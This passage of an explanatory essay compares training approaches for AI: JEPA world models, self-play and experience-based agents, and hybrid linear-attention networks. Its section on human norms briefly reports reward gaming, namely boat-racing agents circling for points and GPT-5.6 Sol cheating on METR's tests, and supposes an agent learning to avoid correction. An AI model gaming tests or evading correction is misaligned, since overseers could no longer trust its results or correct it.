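The samples were tiny, though, and Dinh and Vo chose the training schedule to make the collapse easy to observe, not to get the best text model. They don't claim that predicting representations can't work for language. Wyatt and colleagues mention a counterexample to that claim, data2vec, which predicts internal representations and got competitive results in speech, vision and language. An objective that allows several answers, or one that predicts the meaning of whole passages, might also avoid the problem.

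LLM-JEPA, from 2025, avoids it by keeping the next-token loss. It uses pairs of texts with the same content, such as a description of a program and the program itself, and adds a second loss:

total loss = next-token loss + λ × distance between the predicted and actual representation of the paired text

λ sets the weight of the second term. According to Wyatt and colleagues, training with both terms clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning on tasks such as school mathematics and writing database queries, with both Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. But most text has no natural counterpart, so the method can't use the bulk of a pretraining corpus. The method also adds a loss without removing one, so it could save compute only by reaching the same ability with fewer examples or training steps.

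Two follow-ups to LLM-JEPA appeared in 2026. *ER-JEPA*, by Pu, Fan and Lian, stores earlier training pairs and reuses them, because bringing paired representations together doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. It beat LLM-JEPA on four datasets. *Semantic Tube Prediction* claims that a JEPA variant can be more data-efficient than ordinary language models.

### Predicting the meaning of an answer

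VL-JEPA comes closest to a controlled comparison of predicting tokens and predicting representations. Given a video, the model predicts a vector that represents the text describing it. A separate decoder can turn the vector into words when needed.

*VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect savings even when the target is text. Asked what happens when someone flips a light switch, a model could correctly answer "the lamp is turned off" or "room will go dark". These answers have no words in common, so a token model has to learn each wording, but an encoder can place them close together and save that work. This doesn't contradict Dinh and Vo, whose argument concerns alternatives that differ in meaning, such as tea and coffee, where merging them loses information. Programming is an awkward case for a JEPA because a single character can decide whether a program works.

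For the controlled test, Chen and colleagues trained VL-JEPA and a token model on the same videos, with the same frozen vision encoder and the same number of steps. They trained a predictor with 0.5 billion parameters for VL-JEPA and a language model with 1 billion for the token model. After 500,000 examples, the two performed about equally well. After 15 million, VL-JEPA had the right label among its top five guesses for 41.0% of videos, compared with 27.2% for the token model, and its caption score was about twice as high (14.8 against 7.1).

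That is good evidence of faster learning early in training, but 15 million examples is less than half a percent of what the finished VL-JEPA trained on, so the token model might have caught up later. VL-JEPA's caption score had also almost stopped rising after 5 million examples. Its targets came from an existing text encoder, which had already learned which sentences mean similar things. The researchers classified videos with the token model by choosing the label it gave the highest probability, which also depends on how common the label's wording is.

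The choice of loss also mattered a great deal. In a smaller test with a frozen text encoder, VL-JEPA's contrastive loss gave 23.3% classification accuracy, while plain squared distance gave 13.5%. LeCun, one of VL-JEPA's authors, nevertheless now advises researchers to abandon contrastive methods.

Once trained, VL-JEPA took about as long as the token model to write a text. It saves time when most of the text is unnecessary. On long videos of people doing practical tasks, it monitored the predicted vectors and wrote one description for each stretch in which they stayed similar. Writing at fixed intervals required about 2.85 times as many descriptions to reach the same quality. This could help smart glasses, but not a chatbot, which has to write out every answer.

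The finished model has 1.6 billion parameters and did about as well as several older and often larger models at answering questions about images. It chose each answer from a list of candidates, and Chen and colleagues picked tests of perception rather than tests of knowledge or reasoning. It also scored 65.7% at identifying which of four clips showed the action linking a "before" and an "after" picture. GPT-4o scored 52.0%, but it was given another model's written captions instead of the pictures.

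### Language models as a special case

Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, an opinion paper from June, argues that language models and world models aren't opposites. A world model has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule for how an action changes the state. In a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is choosing a token, and the rule adds the token to the text:

new state = old state + chosen token

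By this definition, every autoregressive language model is part of a very restricted world model. This is formally correct but doesn't establish much, because adding a token to a text requires no learning. As Dubois acknowledges, the only interesting part is how the model chooses the token. His better evidence is the Othello experiment, which showed that networks trained only on tokens can build internal representations of a situation.

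The more useful part of the paper arranges training objectives in a line from next-token prediction to JEPA:

| Objective | What the model predicts | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | The next token | Internet text |
| Multi-token | Several future tokens | Internet text |
| Future summary | A compressed description of the text to come | Internet text, lightly processed |
| Next latent | Its own next internal state | Internet text |
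| JEPA with actions | The representation of the next observation, given an action | Records of observations, actions and results |

The middle rows suggest that developers could get some of the benefits of predicting representations without giving up text. Dubois cites gains in mathematics and reasoning when models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were trained to predict summaries of future text. Dubois also cites a next-latent model that generated text up to 3.3 times as fast.

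He argues that the last step gives up the plentiful data and well-suited network that made language models practical to scale. He estimates that there are about 10⁹ samples with recorded actions, compared with 10¹³ tokens of text. The transformer was developed for discrete tokens, and it may be a poor match for states that change continuously.

V-JEPA 2 makes the loss of cheap data look less severe. Nearly all of its training used ordinary video, and only the final 62 hours of video needed recorded actions. This split resembles a language model's pretraining and post-training. However, video still takes far more storage and computation than text, and the 62 hours covered only one type of robot arm doing simple tabletop tasks.

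The evidence that transformers are the wrong network for predicting representations is even weaker. Dubois objects that V-JEPA 2 cuts video into patches, which makes the video resemble a sequence of tokens. LeWorldModel also cuts its images into patches, but its predictor is a transformer that works with one continuous vector per frame, and the model learned to control simulated objects. Nothing in these experiments suggests that transformers are a bad choice for world models, though they could still prove to be one for larger models.

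### World models that generate detail

LeCun says that world models should not be simulators or video generators, but several companies are building models of this kind. Google's Genie 3 turns a written description into a realistic environment that a person or an AI agent can move around in. Transformer reports that agents can use these environments for only a few minutes and can do little beyond walking and jumping. World Labs, a rival, says such models show "what a viewer would see, not what is".

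World Labs has the same difficulty with its own video model and hopes to overcome it with more scale. Its *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that handles text, images, video and 3D, and the company reports that the model keeps improving with more training compute. Generating detail is clearly worth the compute for films and games, where people want to look at the result. For planning, it means spending compute on a picture of every action that the agent considers and rejects.

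But generative models may need as little robot data as V-JEPA 2 did. According to Inc. Russia, the startup Odyssey claims that its Odyssey-3 model controlled several robot arms after a few dozen hours of demonstrations. It also claims that the robots corrected failed grasps, although the demonstrations showed no failed grasps. If independent tests confirm this, needing little robot data will look like a benefit of pretraining on video in general, not of JEPA in particular.

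PAN 2, which the university MBZUAI released in November 2026, combines the two approaches. It predicts changes in an internal representation and then reconstructs the video so people can check its predictions against what really happens, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026).

### What JEPA systems have not done, and what AMI Labs plans

No published JEPA has done the work that people now give to language-model agents, such as fixing a bug in a large program. Nor has one carried out a plan like LeCun's trip to Paris, with several levels of subgoals that the system chose for itself. LeWorldModel plans only over short horizons. V-JEPA 2's accuracy in predicting a cook's next action drops quickly as it looks further ahead. Chen and colleagues report that its top five guesses included the right action 39.7% of the time at one second ahead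 and 8.2% at ten seconds. There seems to be no equal-compute comparison between a JEPA and a token model on any long task.

Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the funding of LeCun's AMI Labs at $1.03 billion. It also describes preprints that LeCun's circle released in late May, which gave theoretical support for JEPA's training target but showed that current models are still brittle. The company's stated aims go far beyond robot arms. In his slides, LeCun promises agents that have persistent memory, plan hierarchically and handle new tasks without prior training, and he lists possible uses from health care to jet engines. In the long run, AMI Labs wants to become "the main provider of intelligent systems".

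Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, relaying a TechCrunch report, quotes AMI Labs co-founder Michael Rabbat as saying that the company is still researching and building. He gave no product plans or timetable.

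## Is learning from experience cheaper than learning from text?

JEPAs and language models both learn mainly from recordings that people have made. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, and David Silver want agents to produce their own training data by acting and observing what happens. They expect such agents to go beyond human knowledge. Whether this would also be cheaper than learning from text depends on how many attempts an agent needs before it first succeeds and how much each attempt costs.

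### The case against human data

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton's 2025 preprint of a book chapter, argues that a system can become competent at many things by imitating people, but that new theorems and drugs aren't in any text yet. An agent that acts keeps getting new data, and as it improves it reaches situations that a weaker agent never sees. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* summarises the chapter as predicting that experience will eventually far outpace the human data behind today's systems.

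Silver and Sutton also object to ratings by people who judge an answer before anyone has tried it, because such raters can't reward an idea that is better than they realise. They prefer rewards based on results, such as exam scores for a tutoring agent or heart rate for a health agent.

The argument shows that imitation alone has a limit, but a system that starts with imitation may still go beyond it. AlphaProof, DeepMind's mathematics system and one of the chapter's own examples, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more by trial and error. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, also started from human games, yet it played a winning move that it estimated a person would choose once in 10,000 times.

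Silver's position is stricter. Fortune (2026) describes him as one of reinforcement learning's most dogmatic proponents, who has argued that nothing else could produce AI that surpasses human knowledge. Sutton complains in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* that generative AI can't evaluate its own outputs and so can't make real discoveries. His complaint is out of date for agents that test their own code, although people usually decide what counts as passing.

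### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero is the best evidence that an agent can do without human examples. It learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone:

1. A network looks at the position. It gives each legal move a probability p and estimates the final result as a value v between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win).
2. Before each move, a search extends the game tree 800 times. It favours moves that have led to good positions, moves the network thinks likely, and moves it has rarely tried.
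3. The program picks a move according to how often the search explored it, and plays both sides until the game ends with result z.
4. Training moves the network's outputs towards the search's choices and the actual result.

Leaving out a penalty on large weights, the loss for one position is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a)

where π(a) is the share of the search that went to move a. Suppose the player won (z = 1) after the network had estimated 0.2. The search gave 75% of its effort to one move and 25% to another, and the network had given them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. The loss is 0.64 + 1.10 = 1.74. The second term is the cross-entropy from next-token training, with the search's choices in place of a human author's. Because the search looks ahead, it usually finds better moves than the network would alone. The network learns those moves, and the next search starts from a better network.

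AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training and overtook Stockfish after four hours. It then played Stockfish 1,000 times, winning 155 games and losing six. DeepMind used 5,000 of its first-generation AI chips to play the training games and 16 newer ones to train the network, so the play alone would have taken one chip about five years. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000, so AlphaZero needed roughly 240 times a lifetime's practice. It learned little from each game, but it learned fast because the chips could play so many games at once.

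AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go through self-play, was at first weaker than a network trained on human games but overtook it within 24 hours. The human-trained network only imitated people, however, so the result doesn't show whether self-play would have learned faster if it had started from that network.

Self-play also made exploration easy. The agent's opponent is always as strong as the agent, and every game of Go has a winner, so the agent wins half its games from the start. In Ord's terms, that is the success rate at which a pass-or-fail result carries the most information. An untrained agent that has to book a flight has no matched opponent to keep its success rate near half.

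### What a human prior buys

Suppose a task needs ten correct choices in a row from 20 options each, with a reward only at the end. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in

20¹⁰ ≈ 10¹³ attempts.

If earlier training has led the agent to give each of the ten correct choices a probability of 0.5, it succeeds on average once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts. At one minute per attempt, the first success takes an average of about 17 hours with that training and 19 million years without it. At one cent per attempt, the first success costs about $10 with the training and $100 billion without it.

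Pretraining on human data provides this, and the prior doesn't have to be very good. In this example, it is wrong half the time at every step and adds only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per choice, or 33 bits for the whole task. But the untrained agent can't learn those bits by trial and error, because it almost never gets any reward.

Silver could answer that a human prior steers an agent away from ideas people haven't had. Suppose the prior gives the right option a probability of 0.001 at one of the ten steps, much worse than a random guess. The agent still succeeds about once in 512,000 attempts. With these numbers, the random agent would do better only if at least four of the ten steps went against human expectations that strongly, which may be true of some discoveries but isn't true of most work.

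Feedback along the way reduces the number of attempts much more. If the agent got a reward after every correct choice and could continue from there, it would need about 20 attempts per choice, or 200 in all, with no prior. But somebody has to know which steps are correct to reward them, so the reward then depends on human knowledge.

### Minecraft from different starting points

In the game Minecraft, players gather wood, make better and better tools and dig for diamonds. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) write in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that experienced players take 20 minutes on average, or about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get a diamond. Several groups have tried to train agents to get diamonds, using very different amounts of human data.

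OpenAI's Video PreTraining project (VPT, 2022) tested the value of pretraining most directly. OpenAI trained a network to imitate Minecraft players in YouTube videos, then improved it with RL that rewarded each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. With the same RL, an agent that started from an untrained network earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably, which is the first step. The pretrained agent, after extra training on the early game, made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. Its RL run took 1.4 million episodes, or about 27 years of play. The amount of play that pretraining saved can't be estimated from this experiment, because the agent without pretraining never made the pickaxe.

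But a better algorithm can succeed without the head start. Dreamer 3, the agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), learned a world model from its own play and practised in that model. It was the first to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data. Every copy did so within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at 20 steps a second. The task was easier than VPT's in one way, because Dreamer 3 could craft an item with a single action. It also got a reward at each of 12 milestones.

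Tests showed that Dreamer 3 relied mostly on learning to reconstruct its observations, and much less on reward. This fits Ord's point that an agent can learn little from a reward. An agent that learns from experience may still get most of its knowledge from prediction, but it would predict its own observations instead of text.

### Practising inside a learned world

Hafner and colleagues designed the next version, Dreamer 4, for situations in which live practice is impossible. It never touches the game during training, which has three phases:

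1. A transformer learns to predict the next video frame, in compressed form, from earlier frames and the player's actions. The data is 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors.
2. The network learns to imitate the players' actions and to recognise when they complete one of 20 tasks.
3. The agent practises in imagination. It starts from a recorded situation and chooses actions, the world model generates what follows, and a learned reward model scores the result. Training favours actions that turn out better than expected but penalises the agent for straying far from human-like behaviour.

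The model has 2 billion parameters. Hafner and colleagues trained their models on 256 to 1,024 of Google's AI chips and tested the agents in 1,000 one-hour games, each in a new world.

| Agent | How it started | Success |
|---|---|---|
| VPT | Imitation of YouTube play | Sticks in 53% of games |
| Gemma 3 | A pretrained model for images and text, then imitation of the contractors | Iron pickaxe in 11% |
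| Dreamer 4 | World model, imitation, then practice in imagination | Iron pickaxe in 29%, diamond in 0.7% |

Imitation learning worked better when it started from Gemma 3 than from an untrained network, and better still when it started from Dreamer's world model, even before any practice in imagination. Google had trained Gemma 3 with far more data and compute than Dreamer's world model used, so the pretraining's relevance to the task seems to have mattered more than its scale. Practice in imagination then helped most with the hardest items.

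Dreamer 4 is good evidence that practice can add to what an agent learns from human data, but not that it can replace that data. Every agent in the table learned from people playing. People also gave Dreamer 4 a fixed order of subgoals. Without them, a diamond 20 minutes away would have had almost no influence on its training, because a reward 12 seconds ahead counts about half as much as an immediate one. Even with this help, Dreamer 4 found a diamond in only 0.7% of games.

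World models may need less of the expensive part of the human data, the recorded actions. When Hafner and colleagues gave the world model all the video but only 100 hours of recorded actions, it kept 85% of the benefit of having all the actions by one measure of accuracy and 100% by another. It could also predict the effects of actions in parts of the game where it had seen only video. Ordinary video could therefore supply most of the data for such a model.

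### What practice costs outside games

A chess program computes the next position exactly, in a tiny fraction of a second. Dreamer 4's world model needs a whole H100 GPU to simulate one player at about normal speed. At $2 per GPU-hour, 27 years of such play would cost about $470,000, although simulating many players together could lower the price. The world model is also less exact than a chess program. People playing inside it could complete 14 of 16 tasks, compared with five in the best earlier model, but its memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and inventory items sometimes change by themselves.

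Hafner and colleagues point out that training a physical robot through live practice means keeping a half-trained machine safe, resetting the scene after each attempt and supplying rewards in real time. Driving illustrates how much practice can be involved. Transformer reports that Waymo's self-driving system has covered billions of miles in simulation and more than 200 million on real roads, which at 25 miles an hour is more than 8 million hours. A learner in Florida needs 50 supervised hours. But she has also spent about 16 years seeing and moving, so part of her advantage is a kind of pretraining.

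Some work does provide quick, exact feedback. A proof checker can verify a formal proof, and a program's tests run in seconds or minutes. Developers of language models already use RL most in these fields. An agent that started from nothing would need practice environments, as any agent does, but it would also have to explore blindly. In fields such as medicine, one result can take years.

Learning from experience is therefore cheaper for games and perhaps for a few similar problems, where each attempt costs almost nothing and some attempts succeed early. For most other work, starting from text looks much cheaper. A company can pay to pretrain a model once and use it for thousands of tasks, while AlphaZero had to learn each game separately.

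### A world too big to simulate

Sutton doesn't think better simulators are the answer. He and his former student Khurram Javed base their argument on the "big world hypothesis". Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, explains in its notice of a talk by Javed that, under this hypothesis, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent for many problems, and the agent can't represent the best way to act even with unlimited data.

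Suppose a delivery robot can remember 1,000 addresses in a city that has a million. Any fixed set covers 0.1% of the city. If the robot works in one district for a month and then moves to another, it does best by learning the addresses it needs now and forgetting the old ones. More training before it starts work wouldn't help, because it could still remember only 1,000 addresses.

*The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* defines the problem so that the agent is part of its environment. This limits the agent whatever its capacity, so a larger memory would not remove the limit.

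By the same reasoning, any simulator is much smaller than the world. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that the two consider synthetic data "a big mistake". Sutton wants agents to learn in the real world while they work, rather than practise in a simulator beforehand.

The hypothesis is plausible and is a good argument for learning during use, but it doesn't imply that an agent should start without text. The robot would still benefit from a map of the city on its first day, even if it later replaced most of what it had learned from the map.

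### The parts of OaK

Sutton's design for such an agent is OaK, short for "options and knowledge". Its goal is to maximise a single number, the reward. In a summary of Sutton's talk on OaK, the blogger galtay quotes the underlying "reward hypothesis", that all goals amount to maximising the expected total of one such number.

The abstract in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) lists three special features. All parts of the agent learn continually, every weight has its own learned step size, and the agent keeps creating its own abstractions in five steps. For a household robot, the steps might go like this:

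1. Feature: the network develops a signal that is on when a door is open.
2. Subtask: the agent sets itself the problem of turning that signal on.
3. Option: it learns a way of acting that opens doors, and when to stop.
4. Model: it learns to predict where it will be after using the option, and how much reward it will have collected.
5. Planning: it treats "open the door" as a single step in longer plans.

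Planning with whole options keeps the search short, and LeCun's hierarchy of world models is also meant to do this. But OaK would keep creating and replacing its abstractions indefinitely.

The step size determines how far one training example can change a weight. In *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024) criticise common optimizers such as Adam for adjusting step sizes without considering the effect on the overall loss. Sutton's alternative, IDBD (1992), enlarges a weight's steps when new examples keep pushing it in the same direction, since that means the steps were too small. It shrinks them when the direction keeps changing. Weights that hold settled knowledge should end up with small steps, which would protect them from being overwritten while others stay free to change.

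After the talk, the researcher Jake Beck told the podcast TalkRL that he found the design odd. Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that general methods with more computation beat methods with built-in human ideas, yet OaK has a lot of built-in structure. Sutton can reply that OaK prescribes how the agent learns, not what it will find. But prescribing five steps is still a strong assumption about how useful abstractions arise, and there seems to be no published agent in which all of OaK's parts work together.

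### What Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab have shown

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is well funded, although there is little evidence for Sutton's design. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. It will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs on Google Cloud, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

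*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by two of the company's investors, Huang and Lin, describes the plan as a "superlearner" with "No pre-training. No imitation." It would learn everything from its own actions "in a world built to teach it", starting with basic movements, and might rediscover language and science. Silver's use of a built world conflicts with Sutton's view of simulators. Rediscovering language also seems unlikely to save money. An agent couldn't rediscover English on its own, because the meanings of English words are conventions, so it would have to learn them from people or their texts.

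Transformer notes that Ineffable has no product and probably won't have one for quite some time. The company doesn't appear to have published any results. Three of the new cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II at the level of top professionals. AlphaStar started by imitating human games, so even that team's best-known system for a complicated game didn't learn only from its own experience.

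Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, says the lab aims to build an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, and The Decoder adds that the agent should have a trillion parameters. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters would take up 2,000 gigabytes, enough to fill 25 H100 GPUs. At full power, those GPUs use 17,500 watts, nearly 900 times the target. Oak Lab would need very different hardware, or a network in which only a small part is active at any time.

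Oak Lab says its methods will need less compute and won't store or replay past data (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). Not storing data saves memory, but an agent that uses each experience only once usually needs more experience, which is the hardest resource to get outside simulators.

Oak Lab's first research post covers one component of an agent. Constantin reports that a method called NetworkIDBD learned the pattern in its data, while ordinary gradient descent also fit the noise. The result is relevant to step sizes but provides little evidence about a complete agent. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, although that method's published experiments didn't measure forgetting.

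### Human norms as part of the prior

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, gives a different reason for starting from text. He told the publication Transformer that models trained on a huge sample of human writing seem to inherit roughly normal human values, which developers can then adjust. An agent trained on reward alone doesn't inherit those values. In an early OpenAI experiment with a boat-racing game, agents rewarded for hitting targets drove in circles to hit more of them and never finished the race. The same kind of failure would be much more serious in an agent running a hospital. Marblestone thinks we may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising pretrained models first.

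Starting from nothing also takes more work, because the designer has to put into the reward everything that a person would take for granted, such as not blocking the fire exit to save time. However, norms learned from human text don't reliably survive RL. GPT-5.6 Sol was also trained on human text, and it cheated often in METR's tests. Marblestone's argument supports pretraining as a better starting point, but it doesn't show that pretrained agents are safe.

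Silver and Sutton had already given a partial answer in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, where they suggest that the system could revise its reward in response to feedback. If an agent with the goal of making paperclips noticed that people were becoming worried, its reward could change before it used up the world's resources. This would work only if the agent could recognise human concern and didn't learn to avoid the correction. An agent trained without human data would have to learn how people express concern by doing things that upset them, whereas a pretrained model would already have learned a lot about this from text.

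They concede that agents which move away from human data may be harder to interpret, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act independently for long periods. But they expect the physical world to slow such agents down, since an AI would have to wait as long as people do for the results of a drug trial. This delay may make the agents safer, but it also makes training them more expensive.

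## Do recurrent and looped networks cost less than transformers?

Silver and Sutton want to change where an agent's training data comes from. Other researchers keep the text and the next-token objective and try to make the network more efficient. State-space models and linear attention reduce the memory and computation needed for long contexts. Looped networks apply the same weights repeatedly, so they have fewer weights to store but don't necessarily need less compute.

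### A memory of fixed size

An ordinary attention layer stores a key and a value for every token. A linear-attention layer adds each new pair to a single matrix S, which never grows:

S ← S + v kᵀ

The layer looks something up by multiplying S by a query. If the query matches a stored key of length 1 and all other keys are at right angles to it, the result is exactly the value stored with that key. Mamba-2, a state-space model, works similarly but also shrinks the old matrix at each step, so older information fades.

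Problems start when keys overlap. Suppose a layer stores the number 5 under the key (1, 0) and then 9 under the key (0.6, 0.8). S becomes (10.4, 7.2), and the two keys now return 10.4 and 12, which are both wrong. Newer layers use the delta rule, which in its simplest form is

S ← S + (v − S k) kᵀ

To store 9 under the second key, the layer first computes what the matrix S already returns for that key, which is 3, and adds only the missing 6. S becomes (8.6, 4.8). The second key now returns exactly 9, but the first returns 8.6 instead of 5.

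A larger matrix can hold more keys without interference, but there is always a limit. In Olmo Hybrid, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, each key is a list of 96 numbers, so each matrix can hold at most 96 keys at right angles to each other.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, point out that the delta rule is one step of gradient descent on the error in the returned value, which makes such a layer a simple form of test-time training. Later versions also control how fast the memory fades. Gated DeltaNet, the version in Olmo Hybrid, has one fading rate per attention head, while Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) has a separate rate for each row of the matrix. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that switching to KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters.

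The *Olmo Hybrid* paper compares the memory that one layer needs for a text of about 32,000 tokens:

| Layer | Memory |
|---|---|
| Full attention, separate keys and values for each of 32 heads | 512 MiB |
| Full attention, heads sharing 8 sets of keys and values | 128 MiB |
| The same, limited to the last 4,096 tokens | 16 MiB |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1.05 MiB |

The Gated DeltaNet matrices take up as much memory as the shared keys and values of 270 tokens. The 200-turn agent run in the earlier cost example had 400,000 distinct tokens by the end. At that point, a layer with shared keys and values would need about 1.5 GiB, while a Gated DeltaNet layer would still need 1.05 MiB.

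The arithmetic per token also stays constant. According to Wang and colleagues' formulas, Gated DeltaNet needs fewer FLOPs than attention once a text is longer than four times the width of a head, or 512 tokens for a width of 128. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) reports that linear attention becomes faster in practice at about 8,000 tokens. GPUs run ordinary attention very efficiently, so its extra arithmetic adds little time for short texts.

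### Why most models keep some attention

Wang and colleagues trained 72 models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, using six kinds of linear layer and varying the share of full-attention layers. In the larger models, average accuracy on ordinary language tasks stayed at roughly 55–57% whatever the mixture. Scores on RULER, the set of long-text tasks, rose from about 10–35% without attention to around the full transformer's 42% with one attention layer for every three linear ones. But RetNet, whose memory of earlier text fades at a fixed rate, scored close to zero on RULER even with attention layers added.

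These models had a context of only 4,096 tokens, so the best ratio could be different for long agent runs. But the results show that the loss can stay almost the same while the model gets much worse at finding an exact detail, which is why developers don't judge a hybrid by its loss alone.

Attention and linear layers also have different strengths. The Olmo Hybrid team trained small models to predict the results of short programs. In one test, the program stored a list of bits and the model had to give the value of one of them. In another, the program repeatedly swapped the values of variables and the model had to give the final value of one. The transformer was nearly perfect at looking up bits, but its accuracy on the swapping test fell as the number of swaps increased. A pure Gated DeltaNet model tracked the swaps almost perfectly but got only 68% of lookups right in a list of 128 bits,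 where guessing would give 50%. In a third test, the swaps determined which bit to look up, and only the hybrid stayed nearly perfect.

That result depended on a setting that lets the layer reverse the sign of stored information. Without it, the hybrid's accuracy in the hardest version of the third test fell to 57%. Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, an experimental model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, don't use this setting. The setting made little difference when the Olmo team trained models on ordinary text, which is some evidence against their suggestion that better tracking explains why hybrids learn language more efficiently.

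In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) looked for the same division of labour in real text. The hybrid's loss was 0.038 nats lower than the transformer's on content words such as nouns and verbs, and 0.024 nats lower on function words such as "of" and "the". Its advantage nearly disappeared on repeated phrases. In controlled tests, the hybrid was better at tracking people and objects, while the transformer was better at closing brackets. A coding agent needs both kinds of ability because it has to follow changing variables and copy file names exactly.

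### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

The best large-scale comparison is between Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3, a transformer trained with nearly the same data and recipe. Both have about 7 billion parameters and were trained on about 6 trillion tokens. In Olmo 3, three quarters of the attention layers can attend only to a limited span of preceding tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces those layers with Gated DeltaNet layers and keeps full attention in the rest.

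Olmo Hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and FLOPs, a compute multiple of about 1.5. It reached the same accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer. These savings are substantial, but they come from one run of each model, and the recipes differed slightly.

Smaller runs show how much the choice of linear layer matters. The table gives results for models with roughly 1 billion parameters, in bits per byte of text (lower is better) on maths, code and question-answering tasks.

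| Network | Share of attention layers | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 0.682 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0% | 0.677 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 50% | 0.674 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 25% | 0.669 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 12.5% | 0.675 |
| Mamba-2 | 0% | 0.718 |
| Mamba-2 hybrid | 25% | 0.698 |

The Mamba-2 hybrid did worse than the transformer at this size, so mixing in recurrent layers doesn't automatically save compute.

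The Olmo team's scaling laws project that a transformer would need 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion. But the team fitted these laws to models with at most about 1 billion parameters. At 10²² FLOPs, the hybrid's predicted loss is 0.042 nats lower than the transformer's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. The measured saving at 7 billion parameters is much stronger evidence than the projection for 70 billion.

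On RULER at 64,000 tokens, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0% and Olmo 3 scored 70.9%. Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9% when it used Olmo 3's method of extending the context, so more than half of the gap came from the difference in method. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo Hybrid did slightly worse than Olmo 3 with either method.

Olmo Hybrid also kept only part of its advantage after post-training. After training on long reasoning examples, it scored higher than Olmo 3 on MMLU (80.5% against 74.9%) but lower on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition (66.2% against 69.6%). After a later stage of training on preferred answers, it scored 10.1% on AIME, compared with 23.5% for Olmo 3. The team had mostly reused a post-training recipe designed for Olmo 3 and expects better results from data chosen for the hybrid.

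The Olmo team also had software problems. It suspects that small rounding errors built up in the recurrent state, and it had to use a slower software setting to get reliable answers. The next table gives the team's projections, in thousands of GPU-hours, for generating 1.7 million RL attempts.

| Context length | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid, fast setting | Olmo Hybrid, reliable setting |
|---|---|---|---|
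| 8K tokens | 9.1 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 16K | 18.2 | 10.5 | 13.1 |
| 32K | 73.8 | 44.2 | 58.9 |

With the reliable setting, the saving falls from 59% at 8,000 tokens to 20% at 32,000, probably because both models keep full attention in a quarter of their layers, and those layers use a larger share of the computing resources as the text grows. Olmo 3 also stores separate keys and values for every head. Many transformers share them between heads and have smaller caches, so a hybrid would save less memory compared with those models. However, the team found that storing the recurrent state at higher precision gave similar scores without the slower, reliable setting, so part of the slowdown may be temporary.

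### Hybrids in large models

Hybrids are now used beyond research models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) introduces an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters that is built on KDA. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that the model uses KDA in three of every four attention layers, and that in Kimi Linear, KDA cut memory use by up to 75% and made output up to six times as fast with inputs of 1 million tokens. A 75% reduction is about the most to expect when a quarter of the layers still have a cache that grows with the input.

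K3 was close to the frontier at its release. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that K3 ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work by agents. This is good evidence that a mostly linear network can support a capable agent. However, Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, no cheaper than other frontier models. Price also depends on the model's size and the company's margin, so it doesn't show how much KDA saves.

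K3 can accept 1 million tokens, but that doesn't show how well its memory works at that length. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) objects that Moonshot reported benchmark scores at 1 million tokens but no measurements of the memory mechanism itself.

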